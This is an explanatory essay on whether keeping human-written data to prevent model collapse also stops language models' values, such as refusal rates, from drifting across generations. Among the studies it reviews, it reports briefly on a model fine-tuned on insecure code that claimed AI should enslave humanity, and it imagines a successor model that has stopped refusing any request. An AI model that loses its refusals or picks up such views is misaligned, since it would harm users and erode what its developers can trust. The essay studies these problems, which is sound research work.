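# Whether Findings on Model Collapse Carry Over to Drift in a Model's Values

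## The question and the background it needs

Model collapse is the progressive loss of quality, variety or rare content that occurs when developers repeatedly train generative models on text that earlier models wrote. Keeping enough human-written text in the training data largely prevents it. Language models also have values in the modest sense that each reliably favours and endorses some things and refuses others. Does keeping enough human text to prevent collapse also stop those values from drifting from one model to the next?

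Researchers who work on model collapse are cautious about extending its findings to a model's values, even though opinions and refusals are themselves text. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, point out that a collapsed model has not necessarily broken any safety constraint, and that detecting a loss of safety requires testing for specific safety properties. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list as an open question whether behavioural traits persist when models learn from one another's outputs over several rounds.

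### The stages of training

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. Developers set the weights in stages.

Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all of the training text. The model's weights start out random. The model predicts the next token of a real document, and the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes running this procedure over 17 trillion tokens to make a model with 400 billion weights. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may carry on with four more questions, as an exam paper would. It can continue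 a sermon or a rant equally well, and has little settled character of its own.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same calculations to a much smaller set of example conversations, in which a person or another model has written the reply an assistant should give. Afterwards the model answers questions and, if the examples include refusals, refuses some requests.

In preference training, people, or a model standing in for them, compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict these picks, and then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can also come from a program that checks whether code runs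 or a sum is correct. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Models take in human-written text in bulk during pretraining, while developers try to shape a model's conduct mostly in the later, smaller stages. Much of the question's difficulty comes from this mismatch. The stages are also becoming less distinct. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which documents an NVIDIA model, the pretraining mix already includes synthetic data in the style of fine-tuning examples.

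### Why models learn from other models' text

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) defines synthetic data as data that a language model generates and that developers then use to train the same model or another one.

Developers generate synthetic training text on purpose because human text is running short. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) measures the shortage as the ratio of the web text available for pretraining to the amount that a training run with a given compute budget would ideally use. The ratio was above one in the early years of language models. Publicly available text is now close to exhaustion, and the next step up in scale is predicted to need about a hundred times the computation and ten times the data, which would put the ratio at around 10%. Repeating the same text in training helps for a few passes and then brings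 diminishing returns.

Developers have models rewrite what people wrote. For the Trinity models, the data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. It made about 6.5 trillion of these by selecting good web documents and rephrasing them, for instance as questions and answers or in a more instructive tone. Eight trillion tokens would be two-fifths of the 20-trillion-token mix behind Trinity Large, although Sirovatka and colleagues do not state outright how much of the mix was synthetic.

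The largest laboratories disclose less. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that an EU template requires model providers to describe their synthetic data, among other sources. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) accordingly names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated training data for their successor. It adds that specialised models may write examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety, but gives no proportions. The safety examples matter here because a later model may learn how to behave partly from examples an earlier one wrote. Anthropic also lists synthetic data from other models among the sources for its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a 600-million-weight model pretrained entirely on synthetic text generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles,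 with all the training stages merged into one.

Models also learn from each other by accident, through the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages sampled in July 2026, but on over a third of those published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Both teams sampled Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, but Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages that one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues used two detectors and corrected for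 the detectors' false alarms and misses.

Neither number measures the share of AI text in any developer's training data, because developers filter what they collect. AI text is also most common on sites that few others link to, at 27.5% of pages in the least connected tier against 11.6% in the most connected. Still, OpenAI lists Common Crawl among the sources for GPT-6 Astra, and Visokay and colleagues conclude that earlier models increasingly shape the "conventions, style, and norms" of newer ones. Much of the question is whether norms pass from model to model along with style.

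### Recursive training and its variants

Recursive training is a chain in which each model learns wholly or partly from the outputs of the one before. One round of it, in which a model writes data and developers train a successor on them, is a generation. The human share is the fraction of a generation's training data that people wrote. A web page that a model has rephrased counts as synthetic, even if every fact in it came from a person. With α for the human share, the training data of generation *t* are a mixture:

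$$D_t = \alpha_t D^{H} + (1 - \alpha_t) D_t^{S}$$

Here $D^{H}$ is the distribution of human text and $D_t^{S}$ is the distribution of text from the preceding model. Xie and Hu describe the loop with an equivalent formula and note that it covers repeated fine-tuning of a pretrained model as well as training from scratch.

Two choices determine what the loop does to a model. The first is whether new synthetic data replaces the old data (replacement) or is added to it (accumulation). Suppose the first model learns from 1,000 human documents and each model then writes 1,000 more. With pure replacement, the second model sees no human documents. Developers can instead keep a fixed 100 human documents in every generation and add 900 fresh synthetic ones, which holds the human share at 10%. With accumulation, the second model learns from 2,000 documents, half of them human, the third from 3,000,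 and the tenth from 10,000, a tenth of them human. Accumulation keeps every human document, but the human share still shrinks with each generation. People sometimes confuse these two protections, holding the human share steady and keeping all the human documents. Below, an anchor is anything that developers hold fixed across generations to limit drift, and it means a steady human share unless another kind is named.

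The other choice is which weights each generation starts from. In restart training, every generation starts from the same base model, so one generation can influence the next only through the data. In continual training, each generation starts from its predecessor's weights and directly inherits whatever they encode. The fixed base model in restart training is therefore also an anchor, and any stability in such an experiment may be due as much to the base model as to the human text. Commercial practice does not match either regime exactly. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a fine-tune of a prior model, which rules out strict continual training. But its base model is also new, which rules out strict restart training, and its data come partly from its predecessors.

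Researchers often judge the outcome by perplexity, a measure of how surprised a model is by a text, on average, per token. For a text of *N* tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that gives every token a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing blindly among twenty options each time. A model that gives half the tokens a probability of 1 in 2 and the other half 1 in 200 also has a perplexity of 20. The two are very different models, and the average cannot tell them apart.

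### The inference and its four premises

Few writers state outright that whatever prevents collapse also preserves values, but some come close. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask how people can tell whether an autonomous system still serves the goal they gave it. They review the collapse literature, including an experiment in which a small language model had lower perplexity when 10% of the original data stayed in the mix. They conclude that developers must decide which original or authenticated data to retain, so that training stays "tied to the goal that people have set or authorized". This conclusion goes well beyond the perplexity result. However, "authenticated" data could include data that state the goal explicitly, and Li and colleagues also warn that validation data can leave a model's behaviour in deployment undetermined.

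A more formal version appears in the supplement to Campedelli (2025), *A Criminology of Machines*, which is a paper about crime and deviance among interacting AI agents. The toy model there starts from the mixture given above, with a human share that falls over time. It then adds a function *B* that turns a model into a distribution over its observable behaviour, and measures how far that behaviour lies from a human reference:

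$$\delta_t = \text{Dist}\left(B(M_t), B_H\right)$$

$M_t$ is the model at step *t*, $B_H$ is typical human behaviour, and Dist is any suitable distance between distributions. Campedelli hypothesises, without deriving it, that δ grows as the human share falls. He also supposes that agents which learn from each other's output may settle into a stable but non-human pattern unless a "strong human anchor" remains. The inference in question reverses the first claim and says that behaviour will stay where it was if the human share is kept up.

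The reference point in the toy model, $B_H$, is typical human behaviour. A developer who has trained a model never to help build a weapon, or never to lose its temper, has deliberately moved it away from that point, and a pull back towards $B_H$ might undo that work. The toy model cannot represent this as a loss, because every step towards $B_H$ counts as an improvement.

The inference from stable text to stable values rests on four premises. The first two concern the collapse experiments, and if both hold, values stayed stable in training set-ups like those. The other two are needed to extend that conclusion to commercial training, which starts from values that developers instilled after pretraining and adds influences that a simple loop leaves out, such as people choosing which outputs to keep. A failed premise would not prove that values drift, meaning that they change across generations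 without anyone intending it, but healthy-looking text would then be no assurance that they have not.

1. Enough human data keeps the text distribution stable across generations. The next section tests this premise against the collapse experiments and the mathematics behind them, and asks how much is enough, and under which regimes.

2. The statistics that show this stability would register a change in values. A model that refuses one dangerous request in ten thousand fewer times than its predecessor may still predict ordinary prose just as well. Two sections take this up: one on what a value is in a language model and how researchers measure drift in it, the other on what stable text statistics guarantee about behaviour.

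3. What moves values off course is what human data counteracts. Human text restores the rare words and unusual passages that a model's own samples leave out. If values shift for some other reason, because a selection rule favours flattering answers, say, then more human text may do little. This premise takes the most testing. The sections on bias and range of opinion, on whether a trait fades or grows down a chain of models, on traits that pass through data that never mention them, on the loss of refusals and on the selection of training data all bear on it.

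4. Human text carries the values that are to be kept. People have written in favour of nearly everything, and most of them never wrote as an AI assistant declining a request. The last section before the conclusion examines how much of an assistant's intended character is there in human text to begin with.

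## What model collapse experiments measured and found

The first premise is that enough human data keeps the distribution of text stable from one generation to the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls human data the standard remedy for collapse. How well it works, and how much is needed, depends on how collapse happens without it, which can be worked out by hand in the simplest case.

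### A model with two numbers

Let the "model" be a bell curve, or Gaussian, which a mean and a variance describe completely. Training consists of drawing *n* samples from the previous curve and fitting a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those samples most probable. Pretraining a language model follows the same rule, with tokens for samples. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own average. Because that average always sits a little closer to the samples than the true mean does, the estimate comes out slightly low:

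$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma_{t+1}^2\right] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma_t^2$$

With 100 samples, the variance is expected to fall by 1% each generation, so about 60% of the original remains after 50 generations and about 37% after 100.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes this bias, but the chains still collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, simulated 25 chains with the corrected formula, each starting from a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and drawing 100 samples per generation. The spread tended to zero in every chain. In theory the average variance across chains stays at 1, but only because a shrinking number of chains have very large variances. The variance of a typical chain still falls by about 1% per generation. The chains' means ended in different places because each generation moves the mean by a small random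 step and nothing moves it back. After 50 generations, the mean is typically about 0.7 of the original standard deviation from where it began.

A vocabulary behaves in much the same way, losing its rare words first. If a word occurs λ times in the original data, Suresh and colleagues prove that its chance of still being in use after *k* generations is at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). After 100 generations, this lower bound is 63% for a word that occurred 100 times, under 10% for one that occurred ten times, and 1% for one that occurred once.

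If ten of the hundred samples are human and drawn fresh from the original curve in every generation, they cancel a tenth of the mean's accumulated drift before each new random step, so the steps no longer pile up. The expected variance then settles at about 95% of the original, and the mean typically stays within about 0.22 of a standard deviation of its starting point, however many generations follow. This is the clearest example of the first premise. The human samples work here because they only have to counteract noise.

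Even without human samples, sampling noise takes a long time to do damage. Suresh and colleagues prove that the number of generations a Gaussian chain survives grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to a vocabulary. They find that the expected time until only one outcome is left is proportional to the number of samples multiplied by the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of its variety. They calculate that with roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing anything. Real models, however, have gone visibly wrong in fewer than ten generations. Their training sets were far smaller than the web, but finite sampling can hardly be the whole explanation.

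### How real models go wrong

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024), the *Nature* paper that brought collapse to wide attention, lists three sources of error. The first is finite sampling, just described. The second is a limited model class. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps will be wrong however many samples there are. On its own, this error occurs only once, because each later model can represent its predecessor exactly. The third is imperfect training, in which the procedure that adjusts the weights favors some solutions over others and does not find the best possible fit. Errors from all three can compound from one generation to the next.

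The experiment used OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million weights, and wikitext2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. The fine-tuned model read the text in blocks of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset in place of the original text, and so on, so this was replacement. It was also close to restart training, because every later generation started from the model that had done best on the original text. The models wrote by beam search, which keeps only the five most probable continuations at each step, so the procedure favoured likely text from the beginning.

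OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on the real text before any fine-tuning and 34 on average after it. Models then trained on generated text did somewhat worse on the real test set, with a loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", according to Shumailov and colleagues. The generated text was much worse than that increase would lead one to expect. Given a passage on medieval church-building, the generation 5 model produced a long list of languages, and the generation 9 model produced a list of jackrabbits by tail colour. The team also scored the generated text with the first model. Over the generations most of it became more probable, as one would expect of a narrowing distribution, but there was also a growing tail of text that the first model would almost never have written.

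In a second arm, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. Li and colleagues cite this result in arguing for a retained stock of authenticated data. It is weaker support for a 10% rule than it looks, because the second arm trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) and the first for five, so the human share was not the only difference. Both arms also used human Wikipedia passages as prompts in every generation, so even the arm described as having "no original data" was still anchored to human text.

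In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) ran the loop with image generators, using StyleGAN2 on photographs of faces and a diffusion model on handwritten digits. They trained each model from scratch, so pretraining could not have limited the degradation. They measured precision (quality), recall (variety) and the Fréchet inception distance, which estimates how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. When the models trained only on synthetic images, the distance rose and both precision and recall fell within five generations, and the digits were illegible by the tenth.

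Then they changed the models to sample closer to the most typical images, as people do when they want cleaner pictures. Precision improved, but recall fell even faster. The digits stayed legible, but the variety shrank to practically one version of each. Whether the loop reduced quality or variety thus depended on the sampling rule. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos also study how collapse in language models is affected by the decoding strategy, the rule for turning a model's probabilities into words.

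Alemohammad and colleagues also compared two ways of adding real images to the training data. When each generation trained on synthetic images plus the same fixed set of real ones, quality and diversity still declined, but later. When each generation received enough fresh real images, they did not decline.

### What keeps the loop steady

Accumulation is the best-known remedy, and it does not require the share of human data to stay constant. Schaeffer and colleagues credit *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) with showing experimentally that test error grows without limit under replacement but stays bounded under accumulation, and mathematical proofs followed.

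The two-number model shows why. Track only the mean, and suppose every batch of *n* samples adds an independent error with variance σ²/*n*. Under replacement the errors simply add up. Under accumulation, the batch that arrives in generation *t* is only one part in *t* of the pile, so its error enters divided by *t*, and the variance of that error divided by *t*²:

$$\text{replacement: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,t \qquad\qquad \text{accumulation: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{t^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

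After 50 generations, the replacement chain's error variance is 50 times the first model's and still growing linearly. The accumulation chain's is 1.63 times the first model's and will never exceed 1.65 times, although human samples now make up only 2% of its training data. The exact limit is π²/6, and one of the proofs is in a 2024 paper by Apratim Dey and David Donoho.

Accumulation limits the effect of new errors, but errors from the first few generations stay in the data permanently. A steady share of human text instead pulls the model back towards that text in every generation. If the mean in this example stood for some habit of a model, accumulation would preserve an early change in the habit, while a steady human share would gradually undo it.

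*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on Their Own Data* (Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) is the standard reference on training with a steady share of human data. As Schaeffer and colleagues summarise it, error stays bounded as long as the human share stays above some positive floor. The proof also requires that the first model is already good and that training is continual, so that each generation stays close to the one before it. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no leading commercial model built that way. The floor is sufficient but not necessary, since error can also stay bounded without it under accumulation.

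*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob and colleagues, proves that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress, according to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026). This is compatible with the reassuring results above, because Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether a model keeps improving as the data grow, whereas Bertrand and colleagues ask whether a chain of models stays within bounds. If synthetic samples are off by a fixed amount *d* and make up a fraction *s* of the data, the pooled average is off by *s* × *d* however many samples there are. With *s* at 0.1% the error is tiny, but collecting more data in the same proportions never lowers it. A chain of models can therefore be stable at a level somewhat worse than human data alone would have given.

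Nobody has a general figure for how much human data is enough to prevent collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) treats as established that sufficient human data prevents collapse and that small fixed proportions do not, and tries to bound the amount needed. According to Xie and Hu, the safe limit on synthetic data depends on the task. The amount of human data needed also depends on the training budget, because pure accumulation makes each training run longer than the last, and developers eventually have to train on a sample of the accumulated data. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the regimes on three tasks: fitting Gaussians, estimating a density from smoothed data points, and fine-tuning language models. Replacement led to collapse in all three. Accumulation kept the test loss stable even as the human share approached zero. When data accumulated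 but each generation trained on a subset of fixed size, performance declined slowly but did not collapse. This last regime seems closest to what developers do.

### What counts as collapse

Some of the disagreement about model collapse comes from differing definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues went through 28 papers by hand and found eight. Under three of them, collapse means that the average error on real data rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without bound. Four concern the shape of the distribution: its variance shrinks to nothing, separate clusters blur or vanish, rare content disappears, or the models begin to produce material that has no counterpart in the real data. The eighth concerns how quickly extra data improves a model.

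The same result can count as collapse under one of these definitions but not under another. In one image experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, the distance from real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted this as collapse because quality had fallen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same figure that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues read the OPT-125m experiment as showing that perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They see no collapse in this if the word means error that grows without bound, clusters that blur or rare content that disappears. They do see collapse if it means producing material that has no counterpart in the real data, because later models wrote text that the first would never have written.

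Schaeffer and Kazdan forecast that catastrophic loss of quality is unlikely in practice, since existing internet data remains available after a model is trained. They expect models to lose some rare content, though how much and how fast is unclear. They had worked on the accumulation results, so they are a party to this dispute, but their argument about realism is hard to fault. They acknowledge a gap: the guarantees for accumulation cover only average error, and as far as they knew, nobody had connected the other kinds of collapse to the choice between replacement and accumulation. The first premise therefore holds in a narrower form than people usually give it. The *average* fit to human text stays within bounds if the share of human data is large enough or if data accumulates.

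Later work found losses that an average can hide. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) tested Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before and after fine-tuning on accumulated synthetic data. Skills that were already strong could improve while weakly supported ones got worse, a pattern the paper calls "a polarization of competence". Accumulating the data did not protect the weak skills. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, found that factual accuracy deteriorated under recursive training while the text stayed fluent, so checking fluency alone would have missed the decline.

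These results are hard to compare because every team builds its own loop. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues are developing collapsebench, a software framework that runs the full cycle of data curation, training and generation under common settings. They used it for what they describe as the first evaluation of collapse in continual pretraining, where an existing model keeps learning from large amounts of new text. This is much closer to commercial practice than fine-tuning OPT-125m on Wikipedia. Accuracy dropped consistently when the share of synthetic data was high, and realistic curation of that data only partly reduced the drop. Collapse therefore occurs outside toy settings, at least when the mix contains little human text.

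### Eight models and one pool

The experiment in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) shows most clearly what a human share does to text. It tested whether, if one company's model writes most of the new text on the web, other models come to write like it or the speed at which they all drift changes.

One experiment used eight open base models with one to three billion weights from six organisations, among them Microsoft's Phi-2, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Hugging Face's SmolLM2. In each generation, every model continued short prompts, eight to sixteen words cut from human text, for up to 128 tokens. The continuations went into a shared pool of 2,100 texts, and every model was then fine-tuned on the whole pool, using restart training with replacement. In one arm every model wrote an equal share of the pool. In others Phi-2 wrote 28%, 50% or 90%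 of it, or SmolLM2 or Qwen3-1.7B wrote half. Two further arms repeated the one in which Phi-2 wrote half, but filled a quarter or half of the pool with fresh excerpts from human web pages and books. All arms ran for five generations, and one equal-share run went on to ten.

The plainest measure was a count of function words, the twenty most common small words of English such as *the*, *of* and *and*. Per thousand words, averaged over the eight models, the counts were:

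| Who wrote the pool | Gen. 0 | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, equal shares | 211 | 154 | 115 | 95 | 83 | 78 |
| Eight models, Phi-2 writes half | 211 | 152 | 117 | 96 | 86 | 79 |
| A quarter human text | 211 | 157 | 128 | 111 | 102 | 100 |
| Half human text | 211 | 166 | 142 | 129 | 122 | 119 |

By generation 5, sentences in the equal-share arm tended to become strings of loosely related words. One continuation by Qwen3-1.7B began as a description of an animal but included the sequence "worthy grateful thankful held adopted possessed required needed".

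The text stayed varied, unlike the repetitive output that people associate with collapse. At least 93% of each model's four-word sequences were distinct in every run of the main experiment. Within the first hundred words of a text, the proportion of different words rose from 0.89 to 0.965. Xie and Hu list a falling number of distinct word sequences among the signals that developers can monitor for collapse, but monitoring that number would not have detected a problem here. Perplexity did reflect the change, rising from 93 before training to 495 after five generations for the seven models other than Phi-2. It was measured with GPT-2-large, an older model that stayed fixed throughout.

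The drift came from the sampling settings. Liu and Han had used two common penalties against repetition. A repetition penalty lowers the score of any token the text already contains, and a frequency penalty lowers it further with each use. Ordinary sentences repeat function words, so each generation wrote slightly too few of them. The next generation learned from that text, and the penalties removed some more. When they ran a variant without either penalty, the drift reversed, and the count rose from 302 to 339 in four generations. But the models did begin to repeat themselves, until a filter against repetitive text was rejecting about half of what they wrote. A similar but smaller effect had already appeared in the OPT-125m experiment, where a strong repetition penalty doubled the perplexity compared with the original model.

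To separate speed from direction, the researchers summarised each model's texts as a point in an embedding space, where texts with similar content and style lie close together, and traced the point's path over the generations. Another arm could follow that path more slowly or leave it. Whatever share of the pool Phi-2 wrote, the other models came no closer to Phi-2's own writing than they did with equal shares. When Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, the whole group fell about two and a half generations behind, and this delay made up 72% of the added difference in one run and 64% in the other. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote half, the group did not slow down.

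Human text slowed the models' drift and had almost no other effect. After five generations, models drifted 20% less than in the comparison arm when a quarter of the pool was human text and 42% less when half was, but they followed the same path. Models with half the pool human drifted about as far in five generations as models without human text did in two, as measured by function-word count.

It is unclear whether mixing in human text eventually stops the drift, because Liu and Han ran each human arm only once and with light training. The successive falls in the half-human arm were 45, 24, 13, 7 and 3 words per thousand, which suggests that it was levelling off somewhere below 120, well above the 74 that the equal-share run reached after ten generations. In the embedding space, though, the same arm was still moving at generation 5.

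With a pool that was half human text, the models still wrote function words at little more than half their original rate. In the two-number model, ten human samples in a hundred were enough because the errors were random and partly cancelled out. In this experiment, the sampling rule pushed the same way in every generation, and human text could only dilute the push. The experiment did not concern values, but its result complicates the inference from text to values. If anything in a training pipeline pushes steadily on a model's conduct, a share of human data that controls sampling noise may not cancel that push.

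### What the studies measured

None of the eight definitions of collapse refers to what a model endorses, favours or refuses to do. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) notes that earlier work characterised collapse mainly by distributional and language-modelling metrics. It adds a measure of social bias, the closest thing to a value measured in this literature.

| Study | What the loop trained | Measures | Any measure of values |
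|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | OPT-125m on Wikipedia text | Perplexity on real text; probability of generated text under the first model | None |
| Alemohammad and colleagues | Image generators | Distance from real images, precision, recall | None |
| Suresh and colleagues | Gaussians and simple discrete distributions | Variance; survival of rare outcomes | None |
| Kazdan and colleagues | Gaussians, density estimates, fine-tuned language models | Test loss | None |
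| Keisha and colleagues | Language models | Factual accuracy, fluency | None |
| *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* | Instruction-tuned language models | Benchmark scores, divided into strong and weak skills | None |
| Minchev and colleagues | Language models in continual pretraining | Accuracy | None |
| Liu and Han | Eight small language models with a shared pool | Function words, distinct word sequences, perplexity of output, embedding distance | None |
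| *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* | Language models | Social bias | Social bias only |

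## What a value or disposition is in a language model, and how drift in one is measured

Testing the second premise, that a change in values would show up in text statistics, requires a definition of a value precise enough to measure and a method of measuring it whose errors are known.

### Dispositions as rates

A language model gives probabilities to possible replies, so its tendency to behave in a certain way is a probability too. Let *S* be a set of prompts that present the same kind of situation, such as requests for help with a burglary, and let *B* be a behaviour, such as refusing. The disposition of model *M* is its average probability of showing *B* across those prompts:

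$$r_M(B \mid S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} P_M(\text{the reply to } x \text{ shows } B)$$

A model with a rate of 0.97 refuses 97% of the time on average, though it may or may not refuse in any particular reply. Drift is the difference between two models' rates on the same prompts. People have to judge which prompts belong in *S* and which replies count as *B*, and most of the measurement problems below come from one of these judgements.

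*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls such systematic tendencies propensities and distinguishes them from capabilities. More capability is generally better, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, a model offered $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500 does best on average by taking the 50% chance of $30. An overcautious model would take the $10, and a reckless one would take the 1% chance of $500. Similarly, a successor model has drifted if it starts refusing harmless requests or if it starts helping with dangerous ones.

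### Proportions, rules and character

Some of what people call a model's values consists of proportions over many outputs. The nurse in a story can reasonably be a man or a woman, so a model's assumption about nurses shows only in how often it chooses each. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) found that 90% of GPT-3.5's nurse stories were about women. According to *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), about 87% of nurses in the United States are women.

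The proportion of a model's texts that share some feature can drift a long way without any single text looking wrong. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tracked how often OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote characters as women as its training progressed. They asked the base model and the versions saved after each later training stage for stories about people in fifteen occupations, without stating a gender. The odds that the model made the person a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. An odds ratio of 3.14 would turn a share of 50% into 76%, or a share of 87% into 95%.

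Gadhia and colleagues then looked for the cause in the fine-tuning data. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the fifteen occupations referred to men. Neither count explains the shift. The result comes from one small model that changed between training stages rather than between generations, but it is a reason not to infer a model's values from the word counts of its training text.

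Other values are rules for particular situations, such as refusing to help someone build a weapon. A model should follow such a rule almost every time, so the exceptions matter most. If its refusal rate falls from 99.9% to 99%, it helps ten times as often. A model can also start breaking a rule more often in one area, such as fraud, while following it as before everywhere else.

A model's character is a pattern of behaviour that holds across situations with little in common. A patient, candid assistant is patient and candid about tax forms, poetry and politics alike. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have yet to define a model's persona precisely, and treats it as a behavioural disposition specified by a written description and a scoring rubric. Drift in character would appear as many changes at once, some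 in areas unlike anything in the new training data. In an experiment by Betley and colleagues, a model trained to write insecure code asserted, in answer to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity.

### Two imagined successors

Suppose a developer trains two successors to the same model. One writes worse prose than the original but refuses exactly the same requests. The other writes the same prose as the original on ordinary topics but refuses nothing.

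By the definitions used here, the clumsy successor has collapsed, but its rules have not drifted. The compliant successor shows no collapse on ordinary topics, but it has lost one of its most important values. So collapse and drift in rules can each happen without the other. How often this happens in practice is an empirical question.

Collapse measures are more likely to catch drift in proportions than drift in rules. If the clumsy successor has lost variety, for example, it may have stopped writing about male nurses altogether, which is both a loss of rare content and a shift in a value.

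*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Goal Drift Index" for models that repeatedly improve their own work. The index is a weighted sum of four distances between current and original responses: in meaning (as an embedding model represents it), vocabulary, format and overall distribution. The clumsy successor would score high, while the compliant successor would score close to zero on ordinary prompts. Sahoo and colleagues separately check whether responses obey explicit constraints, which could catch the compliant successor if the test prompts included dangerous requests. They acknowledge that such constraints are hard to write for ethical or value-laden properties.

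### Whether models have values stable enough to drift

Many researchers doubt that language models have values to measure. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that models' answers to survey questions about values vary greatly when only the order of the options or the response format changes. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) questions whether models meet the basic assumption of human value theories, that values are stable dispositions that hold across situations.

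Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for the objection in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They collected over 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from five models, presenting the same choices within a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video script, or no task at all. Changing the task significantly altered Llama-3.3-70B's preferences between countries in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the prompt and 5% for changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given region for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

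The usual reply is that a disposition is a rate, and a rate can be steady while single answers vary, as with a biased coin. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) estimates a moral preference by adding up an action's likelihood over many rewordings of a scenario. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. Each model's answers fluctuated around a centre that differed from model to model and was hard to correct by prompting. The centre also moved between successive releases in the same family, so it can drift. Even in the data from Trhlik and colleagues, the overall ranking of 50 outcomes, from saving lives to owing money, correlated at 0.96 on average between tasks.

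The objection does defeat any claim to have found values that a model holds independent of setting. But researchers can still measure drift by checking whether the same prompts, in the same settings, now produce a different rate, even if that rate depends on context. The result covers only the settings they tested. If a successor's behaviour changed only in school essays, a test without them would miss it.

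### Four instruments and their errors

Refusal benchmarks count how many of a list of harmful requests a model refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 such requests to four open models, twenty times each, with varying temperatures and random seeds. The verdict (refuse, partly comply or comply) changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. The verdict on a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time. Two AI judges that graded the same replies agreed on 89.1% of them. Most of the unstable verdicts were on borderline requests. Verdicts were unstable for 89% of requests about copyrighted material and for none of the fifteen about self-harm.

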